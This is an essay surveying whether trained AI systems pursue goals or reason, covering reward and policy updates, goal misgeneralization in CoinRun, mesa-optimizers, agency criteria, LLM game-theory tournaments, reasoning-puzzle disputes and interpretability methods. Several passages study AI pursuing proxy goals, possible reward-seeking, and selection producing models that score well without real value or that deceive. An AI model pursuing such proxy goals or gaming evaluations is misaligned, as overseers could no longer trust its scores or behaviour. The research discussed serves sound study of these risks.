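Evolutionary theorists use a very similar formula, the replicator equation, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its current share times the difference between its fitness and the average fitness. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the training formula for a mixture of several policies and notes that the match is close but not exact. Selection changes the share itself at this rate, while training changes the parameter that determines the probability. A rare action that earns a high reward therefore becomes common only slowly in training. A type's share grows about 25 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%, but the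 robot's probability of going right would rise about 640 times more slowly. Replacing the ordinary gradient with a "natural" one, which corrects for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities, gives the replicator equation exactly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses this connection to derive a training method for neural networks.

The reward enters the calculation only as a number in the training program. The robot has no sensor for the reward and no internal representation of it. If the experimenter moved the reward to the left and stopped updating θ, the robot would still go right 76% of the time. Reward can therefore shape an agent's policy even if the agent neither represents reward nor wants it.

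The reward also contains no information about how the system arrived at its action. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) points out that rewarding the outcome means rewarding a correct answer even when the system guessed. Over many different tasks, guessing is rewarded less often than good reasoning, but a single update strengthens whatever produced the answer.

### What the system learns to pursue

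In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner writes that he doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce reward optimisers by default. By a reward optimiser he means a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the button is pressed, the activity in the robot's network probably concerns the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens that activity. If the robot later found out what the button does, that knowledge alone would not make it want to press the button.

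Selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that seek reward, because it selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. By the same argument, a trained system executes whatever behaviour scored well in training, as people execute adaptations.

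An early experiment showed that a system can learn to pursue something quite different from what its trainers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin brought a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

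The training method also used a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the end wall, where the coin had been in training, and were much the same whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. An agent seeking the positions its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall. The policy had learned a habit of moving right that matched neither the real reward nor the critic's estimate of it.

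In another of the team's games, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. They trained with many chests and few keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. This is much like people's taste for sugar, which evolved when sugar was scarce and persists now that it is plentiful.

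The coin result depended heavily on the levels used in training. Langosco's team found that agents did far better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that learned to reach the moved coin by continuing to learn in the new levels without reward information. The original agents, like Bertsch's bees at the empty flowers, had stopped learning by the time their circumstances changed.

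These experiments show that a skilful policy can aim at the wrong thing, in a thin sense of "aim". Langosco and colleagues count a policy as goal-directed if assuming it has a goal predicts its movements better than treating it as a mere device. This definition puts Dennett's intentional stance in mathematical form and leaves open what happens inside the network. They say their work does not show that the agents searched for ways to reach a goal.

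### Training that produces a planner

Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered that possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Developers optimise every AI system for something, but the system itself may not pursue any goal. A training algorithm searches for parameters that make an image classifier commit few errors, but the classifier does no searching when it labels a picture. Hubinger's team call the training algorithm the base optimizer. If it produces a network that runs its own search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer.

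When tasks vary, training might favour a network that plans. An agent that only ever faces one maze can memorise the turns. Across a million different mazes, it might score better by comparing possible routes internally and taking one that ends at the exit. Training would then preserve this procedure, along with whatever test the agent used to recognise a good route. If every exit in training was in the top right corner, "ends in the top right corner" would work as well as "ends at the exit". An agent that used the first test would later plan good routes to the top right corner even in mazes where the exit was elsewhere.

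This agent would still be executing an adaptation, in this case planning. Natural selection has already produced planners in humans, so a system may act for reasons even if its behaviour comes from what scored well. To find out, we have to look for the planning directly, as researchers have since done inside trained networks.

Learned search also complicates Turner's conclusion. The update rule shows that a system can learn from reward without wanting it, but some systems could still come to want it, since a network could learn to judge plans by their expected reward. Turner originally thought this unlikely, partly because an update can only strengthen thoughts about reward if the system already has them, and a robot at the start of training has none. But a language model has been trained on a lot of text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins.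 Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he had supposed, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

The same ambiguity affects theories of human motivation that borrow from reinforcement learning. De Font Reaulx notes that reward in these theories has to meet two opposing demands. It has to be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal, and it also has to be something of basic value that the agent is trying to achieve. In the left-right robot, reward meets only the first demand.

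### Where the comparison breaks down

Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas a training algorithm calculates which way to move each parameter. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares training to selection among a network's random initial connections, but calls it a "highly directed" form of selection. This difference may matter less than it seems. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that randomly mutating a network's parameters, and keeping or rejecting each mutation according to its effect on the network's errors, is equivalent to ordinary training with added noise, as long as the mutations are very small. Calculating the direction is much quicker, but both methods improve the network in small steps, and neither reveals a better solution if reaching it means first making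 more errors. However, the proof concerns tiny changes to one network, and evolution also works by larger mutations and by recombining the genes of two parents.

A more important difference is that training changes the individual. Sober compared selection to a school that admits only children who can already read, but training is more like a school that teaches them to read. The same network exists before and after training, and it behaves differently because of what happened to it during training. In this respect training resembles the jay's learning more than the evolution of the blink.

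AI systems do undergo selection in the usual sense, since developers test many models and build on the ones that do well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats training data, network designs and training objectives as the traits that such models inherit. In most of its simulations, selection by test scores led to models that scored highly but had little real value. Combining better evaluators with tests that changed over time prevented this, but no single measure was enough. The simulations simplify the process, and we can't infer from them how often real developers select for deception.

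Animals also begin life with brains that selection has already shaped, whereas developers often start a network from random parameters, as *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) points out. Reinforcement learning on a language model falls in between, because the model starts with what it acquired in pre-training, much as an animal starts with its inheritance. That starting point affects the result. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites experiments by Gandhi and colleagues in which pre-trained models differed, after reinforcement learning, in how much they checked their work and backtracked from mistakes.

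Pre-training has no real counterpart in natural selection. A language model learns from millions of pages in which people argue, calculate and correct one another, whereas no cuckoo's ancestors left written reasons for pushing eggs out of a nest. To predict the last line of a proof, a model could rely on which phrases usually appear together, or it could learn something that follows the steps. Either would reduce its errors, but the second would work for more proofs. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, therefore objects that people who dismiss language models as mere text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism that achieves it. She is right that the objective doesn't settle how a model makes its predictions, just as knowing that a behaviour evolved because it aided reproduction doesn't settle whether the animal reflects, but her objection doesn't show which mechanism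 a model has learned.

Language models can also adapt within a single conversation, while their parameters stay the same. If someone explains the rules of a card game she has just invented, a capable model can suggest a move. The parameters are then rather like genes, a fixed inheritance that makes rapid learning possible, and the conversation is more like a lifetime. On its own, the comparison between training and evolution leaves out this much faster kind of change.

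### Does training give a system reasons of its own?

Training changes an individual, so it seems well suited to meeting Dretske's condition. On this condition, a state's content explains behaviour if learning connected the state to the behaviour because of what the state indicates. Butlin tests the condition on AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet occurs with pictures of pandas, and training connects the pattern to the label "panda" for that reason, much as the jay learned to avoid monarchs. AlexNet therefore meets the condition, but it doesn't pursue anything, so Butlin concludes that the condition is too weak.

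He adds that the learning process must be sensitive to whether an output is useful for getting something later. Suppose a robot can open a drawer, which brings no reward but reveals a key, and then use the key to open a box, which brings a reward of 10. A common method, Q-learning, stores a value for each action and corrects it by a fraction of

reward + discount × value of the best next action − current value.

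With a fraction of ½ and a discount of 0.9, the first success raises the value of opening the box from 0 to 5. On the next attempt, opening the drawer still brings no reward, but it leads to an action worth 5, so its value rises to ½ × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The robot comes to open the drawer because doing so lets it open the box. AlexNet could not learn anything similar, because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture it gets next.

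By Butlin's test, pre-training alone does not produce an agent. A model's predictions don't change the text it sees next in training, so it cannot learn to say one thing to bring about another. Reinforcement learning on long tasks passes, because a model that runs a command must then respond to the result. Training on single answers is harder to classify, because it depends on what counts as an output. If the whole answer is one output, nothing the model does affects what it sees later. If each word is an output, it becomes part of the input for the next, and the model can learn to write one word for the sake of a later one.

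This view also has an odd consequence, which Butlin accepts. A system that learned by imitation to copy a reinforcement learner move for move would not be an agent, even though it behaved identically. So calling a system an "agent" is not, by itself, evidence that it is one. *think carefully before calling rl policies agents* notes that researchers were already calling policies agents in 1995, long before anyone could have studied how today's networks learn.

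The rats that earned 500 pellets had a history that would satisfy Butlin's test, but their pressing had become a habit. Butlin says his account is not meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he reserves a higher status, "action for reasons", for systems that use a model of their environment to search through the possible consequences of their actions. That distinction seems right. The drawer-opening robot resembles the model-free rat, whereas a system that looks ahead can reconsider before it acts.

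Sekatskaya sets a lower bar, weak reasons-responsiveness, which she borrows from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent has it if the mechanism behind its action would, in at least one alternative situation, recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Sekatskaya thinks this is enough for the rational part of agency, and that current language models arguably show some of it. Her example is a request to assess a friend's mediocre novel. Nobody can be both a perfectly honest critic and a perfectly supportive friend, and no fixed rule determines how to compromise, so a model that has to be helpful, honest and harmless must weigh these aims in each case.

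Her example gives some support to the claim, but requiring a different response in only one alternative situation is a weak test. A pea root would grow more in the other pot if the nutrients there were different, so the test depends on what "recognise" means. A model that drops the almonds from a recipe when told about an allergy might be responding to the danger, or only to how recipes usually continue after the word "allergy". Fischer and Ravizza came to require more for moral responsibility, namely that an agent recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) also sets a stricter test, requiring that an agent be able to model what would have happened if it had acted otherwise.

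Even a system that responds to reasons may reason badly. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant devised a theory of when learning from examples can be trusted. Roughly, a learner succeeds if, after enough examples, it will very probably be right about most new cases from the same source. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026), he says that language models meet this standard in a principled way when they predict text, because developers know what they want and can test for it. But he sees no comparable basis for trusting the content of that text.

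Rules that usually work can become unreliable when they are combined in a chain of inferences. If a system has learned two rules that are each right in 90% of cases, a conclusion that depends on both should hold in at least 80%, provided that the cases still come from the same source. Each further rule of this kind lowers the guaranteed minimum by 10 percentage points, so with ten rules it is zero. A model can also predict text well without having learned the rules separately and combining them correctly. Rewarding correct answers tests the model's conclusions but not the steps that led to them.

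This is compatible with Sekatskaya's claim. Like the person with the lucky coin, a language model might respond to reasons without reliably telling good ones from bad.

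## Can behaviour show whether an AI reasons or repeats learned patterns?

Ned Block's look-up machine is the standard argument that testing can never show how a system reaches its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined that programmers had written down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and sends the next sentence from it. Its answers are as good as the programmers could make them, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they compiled the list.

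If he is right about the machine, intelligence cannot just be the ability to give sensible answers, and two systems could answer every question alike even though only one of them reasons. Behaviour can still be evidence about machines that someone could actually build. Suppose a conversation has only 100 words, and ten different words would make sense at each point. A table of all such conversations would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model has far too few parameters to store such a table, so it must use the same parameters for many different inputs.

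That still leaves plenty of mechanisms besides reasoning. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. The method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying, needs only the hundred sums of single digits and works for numbers of any length. Another compact method is a shortcut in which you work out the last digit exactly and estimate the rest. If the question is whether 348 + 275 makes 450, 623 or 871, all three methods give 623. If the choices are 613, 623 and 633, someone using the shortcut can only guess, and if the numbers have four digits, the table has no entry for them. Researchers can therefore learn about a process from behaviour alone, but only if they choose problems on which the candidate mechanisms would give different answers.

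### Success in a tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, entered language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, such as tit for tat, and of two language models. Every player met every other, which made 276 matches. Strategies with high scores per move then tended to gain copies, and those with low scores tended to lose them. The tournament ran this way for five phases. After each round, a match had a fixed probability of ending, which the researchers told the models and varied between tournaments.

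This probability matters because a defector loses something only if there is a later round in which the partner can retaliate. Suppose that the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for good. If the match ends with probability p after each round, it lasts 1/p rounds on average (ignoring the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds). A player who always cooperates earns 3 per round, or 3/p in total. One who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 4 + 1/p. Cooperating is better when

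3/p > 4 + 1/p, which means when p < 1/2.

With a 10% chance of ending, cooperation earns 30 and defection 14. At 25%, cooperation earns 12 and defection 8, but at 75% defection earns more, about 5.3 compared with 4. The table shows how often the more advanced models in these tournaments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
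|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When matches were very short, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models could not have relied on memory, because nobody had published results for matches with language models as opponents, and because the uncertain endings made it hard to know the best strategy in advance. Gemini's results do rule out a fixed habit of imitating tit for tat. But even without having seen this tournament, a model could have learned from textbooks that people should defect when a game is likely to end soon. It could then connect "75% chance of ending" with "defect" without comparing any totals. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise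 tests that mainly check whether models' choices match a Nash equilibrium, because these tests overlook how deeply a model reasons and do not reveal the mechanism behind its choice. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so chance may have affected which players survived.

The models wrote a short rationale before every move, nearly 32,000 in all, which Payne and Alloui-Cros used as further evidence. They had two other language models sort a tenth of the rationales by whether they mentioned the likely length of the match and whether they discussed the opponent's strategy. Gemini mentioned the length in about 95% of its rationales and OpenAI's models in about 76%. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time if the rationale discussed the opponent's strategy and never if it did not. These correlations do not show that the rationale influenced the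 move, since the state of the match could have produced both. For example, a run of defections by the opponent could lead a model both to discuss the opponent's strategy and to defect.

A more revealing case is a mistake Gemini made in the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round. It wrote that it expected the match to last four rounds, and then cooperated. The correct figure is 1.33. Four rounds is the average when the chance of ending is 25%, and in that case cooperating with a partner who retaliates is the better choice. Gemini's move therefore made sense only under its mistaken figure, which is what we would expect if the calculation had guided it. But this is a single case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might have produced a number to justify doing so. An experimenter could check by changing the number in the rationale and letting the model continue. The same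 method can help test whether a model's written reasons are its real ones.

### The same game with different payoffs

A model that has only learned how people play the prisoner's dilemma should play badly when the game looks familiar but rewards different behaviour. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models play 16 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 1. They then raised the payoff for joint cooperation to 6 and lowered the lone defector's to 4, but kept the names of the moves. This made the game a stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. The table gives average totals over five matches in which each model played another instance of itself, with no special instructions about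 how to reason.

| Players | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 | 64 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 84.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking | 32 | 68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 |
| *Any two players who always cooperate* | 64 | 96 |
| *Any two players who always defect* | 32 | 32 |

The models in the first row got the highest joint score in both games, but they could have done this by cooperating every time, whatever the payoffs. Their matches against simple programs are better evidence that the payoffs affected their choices. Against a program that always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, they scored about 30 of a possible 32, so they must have stopped cooperating almost at once.

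Mistral Large's results are harder to defend. It cooperated in almost every round of the game where defecting was tempting, but lost nearly a third of the available points in the game where it was not. DeepSeek R1 scored little better in the stag hunt than two players who always defect would have. Defecting is the cautious choice there, because its lowest payoff is 2, compared with 1 for cooperating. But if q is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 5q + 1 on average and defecting earns 2q + 2, so R1's defections would be justified only if it had estimated q at one-third or lower. R1's tendency to defect also explains one of its best results. It scored 62.6 of a possible 64 in the prisoner's dilemma against a program that alternated between cooperating and defecting, where defecting every time earns the full 64.

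With only five matches per pairing, some of these averages are very uncertain. Mistral Large's stag-hunt totals had a standard deviation of 20. Georgousis and colleagues also tried renaming the prisoner's dilemma moves "stag" and "hare" without changing the payoffs, and they report that the stronger models hardly changed. However, their published totals for this version cannot be right. Several models are listed as scoring more than 40 against the program that plays the equilibrium move. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, that program always defects, so no player could score more than 32 against it. The figures look as if they came from the stag hunt, so we cannot use them to judge whether new names alone confuse a model.

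The team's other game shows more clearly what a good test looks like. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move a third of the time cannot lose on average. The researchers tripled the stakes when paper beats rock. The safe strategy is then to play rock and paper a fifth of the time each and scissors three-fifths. Against that mixture, paper wins 3 points a fifth of the time and loses 1 point three-fifths of the time, so it averages zero, as do rock and scissors. A player that finds this strategy has probably worked it out, unless it has seen this version before, because the familiar answer of equal thirds and the tempting answer of more paper are both wrong.

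Many of the models stayed close to playing each move a third of the time. Two such players break even against each other, so the mistake doesn't show in their scores. An opponent who noticed could win an average of two-thirds of a point per round by always playing paper. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The method remains useful as models improve because researchers can keep inventing payoffs that nobody has written about.

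### Choices that fit one utility function

One way to test an agent's consistency is to change the payoffs without changing which act is best. An agent that maximises expected utility and cares only about points should play the same way if every payoff is multiplied by ten, because the value of each option is multiplied by ten too. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tried this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. The models played a game in which they had to keep their penalties low. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 and described the game in English, French, Arabic, Chinese or Vietnamese. They also told the models to be either cooperative or selfish,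 and that there would be ten rounds.

All three models cooperated more at the two higher stakes than at the lowest. Claude's rate rose by about 25 percentage points and GPT-4o's by even more, while Mistral Large's hardly changed. The effect of language was about as large as the difference between models, with the widest swing in French. Huynh and colleagues compared these results with an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread through a finite population. In that model, larger payoffs make differences in success matter more relative to chance, so defection should take over as the stakes rise. The language models cooperated more instead. The researchers suspect this was caused by patterns in human writing and by alignment training, which trains models to behave as their developers want, but they did not compare models with and without that training.

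One could defend a model that plays carelessly for tiny stakes, since working out the best move might not be worth the effort. Cooperating more in one language than in another is harder to defend. Bargaining customs differ between countries, so a player might take the language as a clue to how its opponent will behave, but nothing in the game indicated where the opponent came from.

Mistral Large was the most consistent of the three models on Huynh's test, but among the worst at adjusting to new incentives in Georgousis's stag hunt. A model that ignored payoffs would pass Huynh's test perfectly. The two tests are therefore much more informative together, because a model that understands the incentives should change its behaviour when the ranking of the payoffs changes, but not when only their size does.

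Economists have a more general test, which compares purchases made at different prices. Suppose a woman buys six pears when pears cost twice as much as apples, and six apples when apples cost twice as much as pears. Each time she could have had the other purchase for half the money, so her choices fit no utility function that ranks more fruit above less. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to spend in decisions about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its choices were more consistent than those of the human subjects, but became less consistent when the researchers worded the prices differently.

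A program that always spends half its budget on apples and half on pears would pass this test, but like the price-comparison program it does no reasoning. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that larger language models also choose more consistently between pairs of outcomes, such as different events in the world, and that circular preferences become rare. That is good evidence of consistency rationality in those choices. But the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option, perhaps only out of habit, would look indifferent between the two.

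Consistent choices are better evidence of how they were made when we know what they are consistent with. Za, Panos and Čuhel's *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, some of which seemed to favour copies of themselves. In controlled experiments, however, models cooperated just as much with a stranger if they could infer that the stranger's choices were correlated with their own. A liking for anything described as "you" would not produce this. An agent using Jeffrey's original formula would behave this way, because she treats her own choice as evidence of what her partner will do. The models may have learned this from the large literature on Newcomb's problem instead of working it out, but either way their behaviour follows the correlation between choices, which is what matters in Jeffrey's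 theory.

### Discs and river crossings

The best-known dispute about whether language models reason began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on puzzles whose difficulty they could gradually increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

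On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. As they approached that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. One model could make about a hundred correct moves in that puzzle, but went wrong after about four in a puzzle about getting pairs of people across a river. The Apple team suggested that it had seen few examples of the river puzzle in training.

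Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the language model Claude Opus as an author. He pointed out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three had no solution, yet the Apple team had counted these cases as failures. He also argued that the models ran out of space for their answers. The Apple team allowed 64,000 tokens, the pieces of text in which models write, but the solution for 15 discs takes about 330,000 if each move takes about ten. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print this solution, several models wrote one. He later explained that the paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about the impossible puzzles was correct.

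Lack of space cannot explain failures with 8 discs, where the moves take only about 2,600 tokens. The program isn't good evidence of reasoning either, since it appears in many textbooks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments and let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. The models still struggled at around 8 discs. However, when the researchers left out the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, the models solved ones with more than a hundred pairs.

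Even a real collapse would not show that a model had no method. A model that follows the right procedure, but has a one in a thousand chance of an error on each move, will complete 255 moves correctly about 77% of the time, 1,023 moves about 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves almost never. A person writing out a thousand moves by hand would probably slip too, and we would not conclude that she didn't understand the puzzle. Researchers could start the model from unusual positions in the middle of the puzzle to test whether it follows the procedure with occasional errors or has only learned what solutions look like. The procedure extends to any position, while most published solutions begin with all the discs on one peg.

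The early failure in the river puzzle is better evidence for learned patterns, because a model has little opportunity to slip in a few moves. But it shows that the model's ability depended on what it had practised, which is also true of people, who can be good at chess and bad at bridge.

### Games without instructions

Testing AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles makes it harder for them to rely on memory. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems learn new tasks, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple grid games without instructions. Players must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial, and an AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to the foundation, people can solve all of the games. The best score by a leading AI model at the release was 0.50%.

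Scores then rose very quickly. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Both models played through a harness, a program that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its actions and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the one to use for comparing models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers.

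Anyone who predicted in March that language models could not learn such games was wrong. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the foundation keeps the games it uses for these scores out of general circulation. Players also get no instructions, so they must use the result of each action to choose the next. In this respect, the games resemble the robot's drawer and box more than AlexNet's pictures.

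It is less clear what GPT-6 Astra does when it plays. Once a test is public, developers can generate as many similar games as they like and train their systems on them. A system might then learn that a coloured bar usually shows how many moves are left, or that a shape in the corner usually shows the pattern to copy. With enough of these clues, it could do well in new games of the same kind and still do badly in a different kind. People who have played many video games rely on such clues too. The same model also gained 37 percentage points when one of the two harnesses managed its memory better, so the lower score partly measured how much the model could keep track of, and not just how well it could work things out.

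Changing the rules in the middle of a game might settle these questions, which a higher score on the same test will not. Suppose a player has learned that keys open doors, and the experimenter then makes keys close them. A system that models the game should notice the first surprising result, try a few actions to find out what has changed, and replan its whole route. One that relies on what usually works in such games should keep collecting keys, like the agents in Langosco's chest game. Psychologists do something similar when they make a rat's reward worthless. This test would give better evidence about the process than the difference between 63% and 100%.

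### Do people match patterns too?

These tests rest on the assumption that a reasoner would ignore irrelevant details, and that someone misled by them is only matching patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, checked whether people meet that standard. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories about everyday events, each with two possible endings. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", since the soup is not on the stove. In another, something is north of Ali, he turns around, and it is now either north or south of him.

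People chose the correct ending only 71% of the time, and details that should not matter had large effects. They did better when Chicago was north of Ali than when a painting was. When there was coffee on the table, 79% correctly said it would get colder, but when there was stew, fewer than 1% did. People in a second group, when asked again about questions they had got wrong, tended to repeat their mistakes and even justify them, so they were not simply guessing. The language models did badly on many of the same questions. Across question types, the scores of one fairly small model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated at 0.89 with people's.

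The researchers also examined the internals of some of the models. They identified the components most sensitive to which objects a story mentioned, and those most sensitive to the relations between the objects, such as "north of". Switching off the object components made the models' answers less like people's than switching off the relation components did. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and language models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They consider this ecologically rational, meaning that it suits the problems people usually face, in which the details often matter.

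More than 99% of people gave the same "wrong" answer about the stew, perhaps because they understood the question differently. The result therefore may not show that people, too, merely repeat learned patterns. In ordinary conversation, someone who mentions that Ali turned on the stove probably means that he was heating the stew. A listener who assumes this has reasoned quite well about why the speaker mentioned the stove. People seldom warm coffee on a stove, so the same assumption is less natural in the coffee question. Different interpretations would not explain the mistakes about north and south, but some of the other errors may be sensible readings of the question.

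Similar mistakes can have different causes. The researchers could disable parts of a language model but not parts of a person, so their evidence about the human mechanism is indirect. The models that most resembled people were not the most capable. GPT-5.2 answered 87% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek R1 90%, and both resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes people make. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine how these models avoided those mistakes, and they leave open whether such models use a more abstract picture of the world.

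Their findings still undermine the common argument that a model was never reasoning if it solves one version of a problem but fails another with the same structure. By that standard, most people were not reasoning about the soup, and nor are most of those who catch the under-age drinker but fail the card version of Wason's task. A system that is sensitive to irrelevant details does not apply a general rule reliably, but it may still have such a rule, or might be able to use one if it took more care.

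It also does not follow that people and language models are equally rational. The moves that occur to Kacelnik's chess master probably come from patterns she has learned, but she then compares the moves and rejects those that fail. Similarly, as Studdiford and Lupyan point out, someone who says that a painting moves from north to south when Ali turns around can also reconsider and see that this is wrong. That person's first answer may be no better than a small language model's, but they can correct it for a reason.

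To look for the same ability in a model, an experimenter could explain once why turning around doesn't change which way is north, then ask about a statue, a ship and a friend's house in stories that share few words with the first. A model that had only learned a better answer about paintings should keep making the mistake in the new stories. If the model stopped making it, and could also say correctly that turning around does change what is on Ali's left, its behaviour would be hard to account for unless it had used the explanation.

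## What do the internal workings of trained systems show?

Someone who explains a mistake to a model and then tries new stories is still inferring a process from its results. Researchers can also examine the process directly in a trained network, which psychologists cannot do to the same extent with a chimpanzee. They can record every number the network calculates between input and output, and change any of those numbers while it runs. The numbers are hard to interpret because there are so many of them and nobody decided what they should stand for.

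### Reading a state and changing it

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using the network's parameters, and passes on a new list. These numbers, called activations, vary with the input, while the parameters stay the same.

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what the activations represent. Suppose they want to know whether a chess network represents the move it will make two turns from now. They record the network's activations in thousands of positions, look for a weighted sum of those activations that predicts the later move, and test it on new positions. If the probe predicts much better than one fitted to an untrained network, the information is there because of training.

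The network may still make no use of that information. A boarding pass shows where a plane is going, but changing the pass doesn't change the route. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers also change activations. In activation patching, they run a network on two inputs that differ in one important detail. They then run the first input again, but replace the activations at one place with those from the second run. If the output changes, that place held information about the detail that the network used. In steering, they add a chosen list of numbers to the activations to push them towards a particular content.

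A large enough change might disrupt any network, so in a good experiment researchers also make random changes of the same size and predict how the output will change. Psychologists used similar reasoning when they made rats averse to their food pellets.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. The network processes a position once and rates every legal move, so any looking ahead has to happen within its 15 layers. Without the search, it still reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

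The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black can only take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. A player who looks ahead has to consider h4 before moving the knight. Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test the squares one at a time. For each puzzle, they found a slightly altered position that changed Leela's output a lot but the weaker network's very little. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original.

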